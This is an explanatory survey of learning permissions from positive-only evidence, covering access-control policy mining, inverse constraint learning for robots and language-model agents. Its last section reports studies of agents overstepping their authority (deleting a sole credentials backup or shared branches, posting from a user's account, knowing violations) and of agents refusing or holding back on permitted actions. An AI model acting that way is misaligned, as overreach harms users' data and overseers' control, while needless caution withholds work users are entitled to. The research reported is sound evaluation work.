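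These are reasonable clues for routine work, but they are weaker for rare needs. To protect privacy, Google removes usage patterns that are too rare across its platform before training the shared model. An unusual emergency procedure at one hospital would probably be removed, though the model might still keep the permission if it belongs to a standard role. The model also predicts what people will need, which can differ from what the organization wants to allow. For example, a clerk who regularly looks up neighbors' records is likely to use that access again, even if the organization doesn't want to allow it.

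The recommender ignores some other controls, such as access control lists, and doesn't analyze roles that come with conditions. It never suggests giving anyone more access than they have, except for certain accounts that Google's own services use. It could therefore suggest removing a permission from the French technicians but could not discover that the American secretaries should have it. An administrator has to approve every change.

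### When a mined policy shapes the next log

Once an organization enforces a mined policy, that policy determines which requests can appear as grants in the next log. New data can then seem to confirm an early mistake.

Suppose a hospital wants 40 nurses and 20 pharmacists to be able to open a supply room, and its system initially allows them all. In the first three months, 30 nurses and four pharmacists open it. A miner accepts a group only if at least 30% of its members appear in the log. The nurses qualify at 75%, but the pharmacists reach only 20%, so the miner leaves them out of the policy that the hospital then enforces.

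Over the next three months, three pharmacists try the door and find it locked. They tell their colleagues, who ask nurses to fetch supplies for them. The positive-only log records neither the failed attempts nor the workaround.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses with entries | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Pharmacists with entries | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Logged users whom the mined policy allows | 30 of 34 | 30 of 30 |
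| Entitled pharmacists whom the mined policy refuses | 20 | 20 |

The policy has gone from four under-assignments to none when compared with the log, but it still has 20 when compared with what the hospital wants. If the miner were run a second time, it would exclude the pharmacists again, and the exclusion would seem better justified than it did the first time.

The door was locked, so pharmacists had no chance of opening the room even if they were entitled to, and the second log provides no evidence about them. A careful statistician could still make the same mistake by assuming that each entitled pharmacist had a 20% chance of opening it. The absence of all 20 would then appear to reduce the odds that pharmacists are entitled by a factor of about 87.

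Recording refusals could make this worse. The log would then show that three pharmacists were refused, and a miner like Rhapsody would reject any rule that let them in, even though the refusals only repeat the first policy's decision. The hospital should record which policy produced each refusal, and should ask whether pharmacists need the room, since three of them tried to enter.

Wrong grants can reinforce themselves too. If the first policy had mistakenly admitted porters and several had opened the room, the next log would show their successful requests, and a miner would count those entries as evidence that porters should be admitted.

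### Learning only from accepted cases

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) describes a similar problem, in which a learner accepts or rejects a series of items and finds out whether it was right only when it accepts. The title refers to having to bite into an apple to find out whether it tastes good. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) gives the example of spam filters whose users never check the mail marked as spam, and says the missing feedback can severely impair ordinary learning methods.

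Missing feedback makes mistakes accumulate. A learner that gets feedback on every item can keep its total number of mistakes below a fixed limit for many classes of rules, provided one of the rules is exactly right. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* shows that with feedback only on accepted items, a learner can keep its mistakes to the order of

√(*L* × *T* × log *T*),

where *T* is the number of items and *L* measures how complex the class is. With 100 times as many items, this bound is a little more than 10 times as large. The learner has to accept some doubtful items to find out about them, and some of those will be bad.

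The same difficulty is called "selective labels" when decisions about people determine which outcomes anyone can observe. For example, a bank finds out whether applicants repay their loans only if it lends to them. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* finds that a model trained on such data may never reach the best solution unless the training corrects for the missing outcomes. It proposes a method that accounts for uncertainty, so the learner approves some doubtful applicants.

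Granting access gives even less feedback than granting a loan. A bank eventually learns whether the borrower repays, but an access control system records only that somebody used the permission, so an auditor has to judge whether they should have had it. A wrong denial sometimes produces a complaint, a kind of feedback that the apple-tasting model doesn't include.

The hospital could apply the same idea by letting ten randomly chosen pharmacists keep their access. If each has a 20% chance of opening the room within three months, there is an 89% chance that at least one will, and a manager could then decide whether pharmacists should have access. This is a reasonable experiment for a supply room, but for confidential patient records it would be safer to ask the manager before granting any access.

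## Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Roboticists face a similar problem when they want a machine to learn safety rules by watching someone work. In *inverse constraint learning*, a program infers what the demonstrator was avoiding from recordings of safe behavior. As in a positive-only log, the recordings contain only permitted actions. But the researchers usually also know what the demonstrator was trying to do and how efficient the alternatives would have been, which an access log doesn't record. If a driver takes a long route when a shorter one was available, something on the shorter route was probably off limits.

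### The shortcut not taken

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, built a method on this idea. Let *c*(ξ) be the cost of a route ξ, such as its length, and let ξ₀ be the route the demonstrator took. The learner then treats the following routes as forbidden:

{ ξ : *c*(ξ) < *c*(ξ₀), and ξ obeys every rule the learner already knows }.

The known rules cover the start, the destination and what the machine can physically do. If a route that follows these rules is more efficient than the demonstrated one, it must contain at least one forbidden state or action, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it.

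This reasoning works only if the learner knows the goal, the demonstrator pursues it efficiently, the more efficient route was available, and the demonstrator had no other reason to avoid that route.

### A robot on a grid

Suppose a robot moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and has to get from A1 to A4 in as few steps as possible. The learner knows about the two walls.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
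|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Start | Not visited | Not visited | Goal |
| B | Visited | Wall | Wall | Visited |
| C | Visited | Visited | Visited | Visited |
| D | Not visited | Not visited | Not visited | Not visited |

The robot could reach its goal in three steps along row A, but it goes down to row C, across and back up, which takes seven. It leaves six open cells unvisited. If the learner looked only at the visited cells, each of the six could be allowed or forbidden, so 2^6 = 64 maps would fit. Because the robot didn't take the three-step path, the learner can rule out the 16 maps in which A2 and A3 are both allowed. The other 48 forbid A2, A3 or both, and the learner can't tell from the demonstration which of them is correct.

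Suppose the robot's next task is to fetch something from A2, and it goes straight there. A2 must be allowed, so A3 is forbidden. That leaves 16 maps, which differ only in row D. Any route from A1 to A4 through row D takes at least nine steps, so the robot had no reason to go there even if it was allowed to.

Other tasks could show whether some cells in row D are forbidden, but the status of the corner cell D1 is harder to determine. Any route that passes through D1 has an equally short alternative through C2, which is open. Avoiding D1 therefore never lengthens the robot's route, and is never evidence that D1 is forbidden, unless a task starts or ends there.

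Chou and colleagues did a similar calculation on a 5×5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstrations, about 33.6 million forbidden sets were possible.

| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the demonstrated routes | Sets that also fit the unused shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three sets differed on two cells. No further task could distinguish them, because every unused shortcut through one of the cells also went through the other.

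### When a detour is not evidence

The learner can't infer anything about A3 from a detour if it is wrong about the robot's goal. The robot might have gone through row C because its job included inspecting that row.

People also take inefficient routes. Chou and colleagues let the demonstrator's routes cost up to 1 + δ times as much as the cheapest permitted route. The learner then treats a route as forbidden only if it costs less than *c*(ξ₀)/(1 + δ). In the grid, the three-step path remains evidence as long as 1 + δ is below 7/3, or about 2.3. For a five-step path, the limit would be 1.4.

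They tried this with people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. They treated alternatives with a cost below 90% of the human route's as certainly forbidden, and those between 90% and 100% as forbidden with a probability that fell as the cost rose. The learned map had a larger error than in any of their other experiments.

The direct route must also have been possible, and the demonstrator must have known about it. The 2018 method checks whether a route is possible using equations for how the machine moves, but it can't check what the demonstrator knew. An employee who doesn't know he may book the video studio also takes a detour, although nothing forbids the direct route.

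A learner can rule out other reasons for a detour most easily when it knows what they might be. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, studied robots that carry furniture together. One robot sees an obstacle and swerves, and its partner infers the obstacle's position from the difference between the expected and actual movement. If the obstacle is a circle of known size, a single swerve can be enough to locate it, but only if the obstacle caused the swerve. The robots also swerve to keep the right distance from each other, so the program first checks whether that explains the movement.

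Yang and Sibai (2025) point out in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* that, without such a check, the learner forbids safe states that an expert skipped when departing from the expected behavior for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Finding cells that must be forbidden

In larger problems, Chou and colleagues look for unused shortcuts by generating random alternatives to the demonstrated route and keeping those that obey the known rules and score better on the task's objective. They then use an integer program, a search over yes-or-no choices, to look for a map in which every demonstrated cell is safe and each of those alternatives contains at least one forbidden cell.

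A long shortcut is weak evidence because any of its cells could be the forbidden one. The program therefore also changes small parts of a demonstration. If moving a single point shortens the route, the new point must be forbidden, since all the others belong to a safe route.

Many maps may still fit the evidence. To find which cells are certainly forbidden, the program takes each unvisited cell in turn, assumes it is safe, and looks for a map that fits all the evidence. If there is none, the cell must be forbidden. However, the program can prove this only for cells within one time step of the forbidden region's edge. A route to a deeper cell would have to pass through other forbidden cells, and any of those could explain why the demonstrator avoided the route.

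In this version, only cells that a demonstrator visited are certainly safe. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, went further by assuming that the forbidden region has a simple shape, such as a box. An unvisited point is then safe if every box that fits the evidence excludes it. The program can label any point "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure", where "unsure" means that some fitting boxes contain the point and others don't.

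Complicated regions need several boxes, and the guarantees hold only if the program allows enough of them. Chou and colleagues note that no amount of data can establish how many are enough, because part of the region may never have affected a demonstration. The same problem arises in policy mining when choosing how many rules to allow.

*DEMONSTRATE (2025)*, a method for controlling robots through language, still uses this idea. It simulates random control inputs and treats any that score lower on the cost function than the demonstration as constraint violations.

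### Finding the most likely constraints

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced certainty with probability. They assume that the demonstrator usually takes good routes but sometimes takes worse ones, with the probability of a route ξ proportional to e^*R*(ξ), where *R*(ξ) is its total reward. For *N* independent demonstrations and a set of constraints *C* that none of them breaks,

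P(demonstrations | *C*) = (product of e^*R*(ξ) over the demonstrations) / *Z*(*C*)^*N*,

where *Z*(*C*) is the sum of e^*R*(ξ) over all the routes that *C* allows. The numerator is the same for every such *C*, so the most likely constraints are those that remove the most from *Z*(*C*) without ruling out a demonstration.

Suppose each step in the grid reduces the reward by one unit and routes never revisit a cell. With no constraints, the seven-step route has a probability of 1.8%. Forbidding A3 raises this to 55%, and forbidding row D as well raises it to 100%. Ten seven-step demonstrations are therefore more than 400 times as likely under both constraints as under the A3 constraint alone.

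As with the size principle, the strength of this evidence depends on an assumption about behavior. Here the assumption is that each extra step makes a route e (about 2.7) times less likely, so the robot should sometimes have entered row D if it were permitted. If each extra step made a route 150 times less likely, the ten demonstrations would favor the hypothesis that row D is forbidden by a factor of only 1.003.

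Scobee and Sastry point out that if the learner can forbid any combination of states and actions, the most likely answer is always to forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do, which is the closed-world assumption again. To avoid this, their program adds one constraint at a time and stops when the next one would improve the match with the demonstrations by less than a chosen threshold.

In a test on an artificial 9×9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the program found real constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move the demonstrator would rarely have wanted to make. A second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. Recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle were used to learn how people move when nothing is in the way. The program detected the obstacle but also marked three open squares as forbidden.

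### Learning from several tasks

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) addresses the tendency of inferred constraints to forbid whatever the expert didn't do. The method alternates between training a simulated robot to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint and revising the constraint to penalize what the robot did that the expert didn't.

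A constraint inferred from demonstrations of a single task can forbid far too much. Training methods often encourage a robot to vary its behavior, so it has some chance of reaching every state. The constraint that best separates the robot from the expert then forbids every state the expert didn't visit. Kim and colleagues therefore combine demonstrations of several tasks that share the same constraint, since a state that looks forbidden in one task may be necessary in another.

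One test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with ten tasks. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed. Learning a single constraint from all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze.

The conditions for recovering a constraint exactly are much stricter. Kim and colleagues' proof requires as many distinct expert behaviors as there are combinations of state and action, which would be 56 for the grid's 14 open cells and four moves. The constraint must also keep every expert from earning a higher reward. Kim and colleagues consider these conditions unrealistic and prove a weaker result. If tasks are drawn at random from one source, a constraint learned from enough of them lets the robot perform, on average, nearly as well and as safely as the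 expert on new tasks. The robot could still fail seriously on a rare task.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) addresses the same overcaution by combining reward and estimated safety in a single score for each action.

### Failure and unavoidable failure

These methods may not recover the rule the demonstrator had in mind, even with perfect data. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that the learned set contains both the failures and all the states from which failure is unavoidable. Control engineers call this larger set a backward reachable tube.

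Suppose a car is traveling at 10 meters per second toward a tree, on a road too narrow to steer around it. If the brakes slow the car by 5 meters per second every second, it needs 10 meters to stop. If it is still going 10 meters per second when it is 9 meters away, it hasn't hit the tree yet but can no longer avoid it. A safe driver never gets into that situation, so no safe demonstration includes it.

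The proof follows the same reasoning. Avoiding failure requires avoiding every state that inevitably leads to it, so an expert trying to avoid only the tree behaves the same as one trying to avoid the larger set, and we can't tell them apart from their demonstrations. If the demonstrations also cover every other state, the states the expert never visits are exactly the larger set.

Qadri and colleagues checked this by applying Kim and colleagues' method to about 200 demonstrations of a simulated car driving around a circular obstacle. One version of the car could change its speed and direction about twice as sharply as the other. The learned regions resembled the calculated regions of unavoidable failure, and the less agile car's region was larger.

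The result matters when a different machine uses the learned constraint. With brakes half as strong, the car in the example needs 20 meters to stop. A constraint learned from this car will forbid traveling at 10 meters per second at any distance under 20 meters, although the original car could safely do so at 15. A constraint learned from a very agile machine works well for a less agile one, because it covers little more than the obstacle and the less agile machine's planner can work out its own stopping distance. If the first machine was only moderately agile, the constraint can again be too cautious, because the second machine's planner adds its own safety margin to a region that already includes one.

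Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several machines and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. When learned correctly, each machine's set of forbidden states includes the actual failures, so the overlap does too, and it shrinks toward them as the machines become more varied. A real failure that any one set wrongly omits will also be missing from the overlap. Research on inferring goals offers some support for using varied machines. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations on as few as two machines that move in sufficiently different ways can resolve the ambiguity about a demonstrator's reward.

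The larger set is more useful for some purposes. Yang and Sibai use it to train safety filters, which override a controller's commands before failure becomes unavoidable. In four simulated systems, their filters performed about as well as ones trained with correct safety labels.

### Simulated shortcuts

Many methods that can handle complicated constraints require either exploration by the machine, which may be dangerous, or recordings of possibly unsafe behavior. The method in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) needs only safe demonstrations and a known reward. It first learns from the demonstrations how the machine moves. It then randomly changes short stretches of the expert's commands and simulates the results. If a changed stretch would have earned more reward than the original, including the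 estimated value of the state it ends in, the method treats it as a violation.

This inference is provably correct if the expert is perfect and the simulation and value estimates are exact. If every step of the better stretch were permitted, the expert could have taken it and then continued in the best permitted way, which contradicts the assumption that the expert's route was the best permitted one.

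In four simulated mazes, the forbidden regions that the program learned overlapped with the true ones by 0.71 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also uses possibly unsafe recordings, scored 0.43. In five robot-control tasks, robots trained with the new method's constraints committed 35% to 97% fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE.

The proof shows only that at least one step in a better stretch is forbidden, as with the three-step path in the grid. But the program raises the average penalty over the whole stretch, so it can penalize permitted steps too. Zhang and colleagues justify this by reporting that a large share of the states in such stretches were forbidden. That share may be smaller in a long shortcut with a single forbidden cell.

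### When nobody knows the goal

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied a case closer to an access log. They assume that the demonstrators behave safely but have different, unknown goals, like drivers going to different places. The learner then can't tell which unused routes would have helped a driver reach their destination.

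Lindner and colleagues consider constraints that limit average behavior, such as how long a car spends too close to others. If one safe driver averages two minutes of this per trip and another averages four, someone who tosses a coin to choose between their driving styles averages three. Both drivers are within the limit, so the mixture must be too. The method accepts any behavior whose averages match some mixture of the demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues prove that no other behavior is certain to be safe, because for each one there is a possible constraint that forbids it and allows every demonstration.

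Lindner and colleagues' method can generalize when the constraint depends on broad features such as speed and distance, because it also counts a new route as safe if its average features match those of a mixture of demonstrations. But if every cell of a grid is its own feature, no mixture enters a cell that all the demonstrators avoided, so the method only repeats recorded behavior. Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to mixtures of past behavior may do very badly on a new task. But with enough varied and nearly optimal demonstrations, the method performs as well as if it knew the constraints, provided the new goals resemble the old ones.

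### Applying this to access logs

A log of grants doesn't record what anyone was trying to do, so we can't tell from it which shortcuts they passed up. A policy miner could still use Chou and colleagues' three answers, "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure". But if its rule language can express "allow everyone", it could never answer "unsafe", because that policy fits any set of grants.

Other records sometimes show what a person was trying to do. Suppose a help-desk ticket shows that an employee needed a sales report, and the log shows that a colleague exported it for her. Opening it herself would have been quicker, so she probably couldn't, or thought she couldn't. An organization can also compare behavior against a baseline, as Scobee and Sastry did with the empty room. If staff open a folder directly until the system changes and then start asking colleagues for its contents, the change probably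 blocked them.

Such detours mostly reveal the implemented policy. From the pharmacists' detour around the locked supply room, a learner would correctly infer that the system keeps them out, but it wouldn't discover that the hospital wants to let them in. A driver giving a demonstration is free to hit the tree, so avoiding it reflects the driver's own idea of what is allowed. The closest equivalent is a hospital that relies on its clerks to open only the records they need. A clerk there who phones another department for information she could have looked up herself may believe that she shouldn't open the record.

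The hospital's emergency account resembles row D, because doctors have no reason to use it on an ordinary day. If the login service failed and doctors waited an hour for it to return instead of using the emergency account, that would be evidence that they couldn't use the account or didn't know about it.

Combining tasks is riskier with access logs than in robotics, because Kim and colleagues' tasks all share one constraint, while people with different jobs have different permissions. In the 48-user example, combining the records of French managers and French technicians would give the technicians access that the organization wants to deny them. Combining the records of people who have the same job but different assignments is safer.

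Access logs can also involve a form of unavoidable failure. Suppose clerks may open a purchase form but only managers may submit it. Clerks have no reason to open a form they can't submit, so the log contains no record of a clerk opening one. A miner might then produce a policy that forbids clerks from opening the form. If the organization later lets clerks submit it, that policy would still prevent them from opening it.

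## Language-model agents that infer their own permissions

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending email, and other software carries them out. The user usually describes a task in a sentence or two and gives the agent far more access than the task needs. Like most methods for learning constraints from demonstrations, and unlike a policy miner, the agent has a description of the goal. It still has to work out which actions the user would allow, and it can assume too much permission or too little.

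### What an agent has to go on

*PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, proposes treating the wording of a task as a kind of permission, so that a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob has implicitly authorized that transfer and nothing else. Web services today usually grant permission for transfers in general, which would also let the agent send $5,000 to somebody else.

Users rarely list what is off limits, so an agent has to infer it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a casual request to clean up a folder of five files. Two are project files, two are trash, and one is an old backup with the only copy of the credentials for a live system. The user authorized deleting only the two trash files, but three of the four coding agents tested also deleted the credentials.

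Written rules remove most of this uncertainty, but someone has to write them. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), the model Qwen3.5-27B correctly judged 99.1% of 1,215 requests against written policies, with one wrong approval and ten wrong denials. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 systems that adapt an agent's permissions to each user. Five of them require no rules and instead use context, such as the user's request, to predict what to allow.

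The agent may also have a record of what the user approved before. This is the closest thing it has to an access log.

### Approval histories

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

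A history with 3% to 7% refusals consists almost entirely of permitted actions, like the real logs that Cotrini Jimenez examined. It also contains only actions that the agent proposed.

Many of the approvals are careless. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, and about 5% refused after 50 or more prompts.

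We can use these figures to estimate how much an approval reveals. Suppose users approve 97% of the commands they want and, like the testers, 86.4% of the dangerous ones. An approval then multiplies the odds that the user wants the command by only about 1.12 (0.97/0.864), and a refusal divides them by about 4.5 (0.136/0.03). Ten independent approvals would roughly triple the odds, and a single refusal would more than cancel that increase. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different groups of people.

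People read some approval requests more carefully than others. Claude Code users, for example, reject 39% of the plans it presents. A record of rejected plans would contain many more negative examples, although a user may reject a plan because it is a bad idea rather than because it exceeds the agent's permissions.

Users also write standing rules that let Claude Code run certain commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and that another 43% had rules it considers nearly as broad. Such a rule stops the prompts, so the history can no longer record a refusal that would show the rule is too broad.

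### How far one approval extends

Suppose a programmer has three projects, each with 20 branches (parallel versions of the code), and approves an agent's request to delete one branch. The approval could cover only that branch, any branch in the same project, or any branch in any of the three projects. These readings allow 1, 20 and 60 deletions respectively.

The approval doesn't favor any reading over the others, because the agent proposed this branch when the task called for it and would have made the same request under every reading. The size principle would favor the narrowest reading over the broadest by 60 to 1 if the branch had instead been drawn at random from those the programmer would let the agent delete.

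The right reading also varies with the situation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that their permission decisions depended on the task, the environment, and the action's scope, risk and reversibility. Someone who lets an agent delete files on a test system may not want it to do the same on a live one.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews risky actions in place of the user. The reviewer treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, much like Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it deleted branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only their local copies. Auto mode is supposed to block such a deletion.

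In Anthropic's March test, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its permissions. The 17% is a rough estimate because the sample was so small. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved as consent. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier, but Anthropic says one approval doesn't establish a pattern.

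Michael and Roesner criticize two systems that generalize from a user's choices, updating their policies without letting the user prevent or reverse the update. Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

An agent can also ask the user how far an approval should extend, as a learner in access control might ask an administrator about a whole rule. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes ConLeash, a system that offers several options, from narrow to broad, and turns the user's choice into a reusable rule. When a later action falls outside the rule, ConLeash asks again. Users can also set limits that no later approval overrides, such as never sending project files to outsiders.

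People may not want to choose a general rule, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised a simulated agent. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent acted.

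The agent then tried seven things that nobody had asked for. Across the 35 people who had set rules, 148 of the 245 attempts succeeded. Participants approved 133 of these when the agent asked, and the other 15 went through automatically under an "allow" rule. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who had set no rules and answered a prompt for every action.

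### Predicting a user's decisions

A program could instead learn a user's preferences from earlier answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed 205 people situations in which an assistant could share their data with a tool, such as passport details with a travel-booking service. For each type of data, participants chose to always share it, share it once, refuse once or always refuse.

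The predictor used OpenAI's o3-mini model, which read a participant's background and past decisions. A second program added recommendations based on people who had made similar choices. The table shows how the predictor's accuracy varied with the number of past queries, each of which could involve several decisions about data.

| Past queries from the user | Accuracy | Share of refused requests that the model would allow |
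|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

The first few queries helped the most, raising accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. But the data contained 5,244 grants and 2,319 refusals, so a program that always answered "allow" would be right 69.3% of the time, more often than the model was when it had no history. The model was still more useful, because the program would have allowed every request that people refused.

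The model was 94.4% accurate when it answered only the requests it was highly confident about. These made up 25.9% of requests, and it left the rest to the user.

These results depend on having refusals to learn from, which made up 31% of the decisions in this study, compared with 3% to 7% in Claude Code's approval histories. If a history is 97% approvals, a program could reach 97% accuracy by approving everything. Wu and colleagues also left out the one-time answers, so the figures apply only to cases in which people had a settled preference.

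A model can extend approvals too far. One participant usually shared data when the topic was travel, health or the smart home, but refused when it was finance, shopping or social activities. The model was right about this person only 49% of the time, and Wu and colleagues suspect that it applied the person's habits in one group of topics to the other.

Predicting what someone will approve also differs from finding out what they should approve. Wu and colleagues included some data that the tools didn't need. When participants mistakenly thought such data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time, and a perfect predictor of their choices would repeat those mistakes.

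### Writing a permission list before starting

An agent could also decide what access a task requires before starting it, so that the system can block everything else. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, May 2026) tests this with AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 tasks. In each task, a model reads an instruction, inspects the computer's files and lists which ones the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Programs then check whether the agent can complete the task with the listed permissions and whether an attacker could exploit them.

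Leading models often left out permissions that the task required and, in the same list, granted ones it didn't need. Suppose the task is to run a script that produces a monthly report. A model might omit write access to a temporary folder the script needs, causing the task to fail, and also grant access to customer records that the script never opens. Making the model grant permissions more sparingly might remove access to the customer records but wouldn't add access to the temporary folder.

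More reasoning made each model more consistent in its own kind of error, with some models granting too much permission and others too little.

Yan, Weng and colleagues attribute the problem to asking for everything at once, since the model must find all the necessary permissions while rejecting all the unnecessary ones. Their remedy splits the work into two steps:

1. The model simulates the task from start to finish and lists every permission it might need.
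2. It then reviews each entry, checking whether the task really calls for it and whether it exposes anything sensitive.

For models that tended to grant too little, this raised success on tasks involving sensitive files by up to 15.8%. It also made attacks less successful against every model tested. The review covers only permissions already on the list, so it can't restore one that the simulation missed.

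A task can have more than one minimal set of permissions, so there isn't always a single correct list. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. It found multiple minimal sets for about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to email, files and other office data, and for 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. The alternatives always allowed different operations, so choosing between them requires knowing which extra access the user minds least.

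### What agents do when the boundary is unclear

A model that writes a sensible permission list may still act differently during a task. In July 2026, Ji, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* with 69 software-operations tasks, such as deleting old branches. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action and the target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared system. The agents could act without asking for confirmation.

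They tested five combinations of software and model, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. The agent changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted, and in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs.

Agents did worst when the instruction left the target unclear. When it named the exact target, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs where they acted. That share fell to 8.6% when the instruction used a phrase like "the old one" that fit several candidates. The agents usually picked a plausible candidate from the files around them.

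Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would have affected a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%). An agent that weighed the harm of acting wrongly against the harm of holding back needlessly would need to be much surer before acting on the shared system. Most of the models tested were small, and larger ones may be more careful.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October 2026. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, has 286 tasks based on 44 real cases. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts a message there from the user's account. In every task, the agent can take the forbidden action but does not need it to finish.

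Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 did something unauthorized in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3. With more reasoning, the rate barely changed, going from 19.3% to 19.1%. The benchmark checks only for particular unauthorized actions in each task, so it could miss others.

An agent could get a perfect score on that measure by doing nothing. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), also from October, counts unnecessary caution as well. Ten models judged whether to go ahead with a proposed action in 156 short scenarios, and Pochampally compared their answers with the majority view of three computer-science students. The table shows five of the models.

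| Model | Would act when the students would not | Would hold back when the students would act |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

Every model made both errors often. GPT-OSS-20B did worse than Claude Sonnet 5 on both, so the models differ in more than caution. The reference is small and imperfect, since it comes from three students who all agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios.

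Some scenarios came in pairs that differed in one detail. In one pair, the agent proposes to move a meeting. The user has asked it to move the meeting in one version, and only to check the calendar for conflicts in the other. When the user hadn't asked for the action, each model's willingness to take it fell by at least 78 percentage points. The students were less strict, and their votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%.

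That caution may not carry over to real work. Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, and every model asked the user less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. It isn't clear what caused the drop, because the two tests differed in several ways. For example, the models had to come up with the action themselves in the second test.

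All of these error rates also depend on what the researchers counted as unauthorized. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) scored the same agent behavior under several definitions of an unauthorized change. The rate was 15.2% under the default definition, 13.3% when permission to change an item was treated as permission to do anything to it, and 7.6% when only changes visible to outsiders counted. The ranking of the models changed much less.

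### Misjudgments, knowing violations and missing boundaries

The forum post *the tests passed the patch still guessed*, from August 2026, distinguishes between boundaries that are stated, inferable or undefined. An agent that crosses a boundary may have known about it, misjudged it when it could have inferred it, or had no way of telling where it was.

| Failure | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
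| Misjudgment | The project's files show that a branch belongs to a colleague, but the agent takes it for the user's and deletes it | Better inference from the available evidence |
| Knowing violation | The user says not to delete anything, and the agent can repeat this instruction but deletes a file | A system that blocks the action |
| Missing boundary | The user says to delete "the old branch", and three branches fit | A question to the user or a written rule |

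A policy miner has to deal with misjudgments and missing boundaries. In the 48-user example, a miner that refuses all American engineers has misjudged the evidence, since four of them appear in the log. The French technicians are an example of a missing boundary because they have no entries. A language-model agent may also commit knowing violations, in which it correctly infers what the user wants and does something else. An access-control system doesn't have this problem because it just applies the mined policy.

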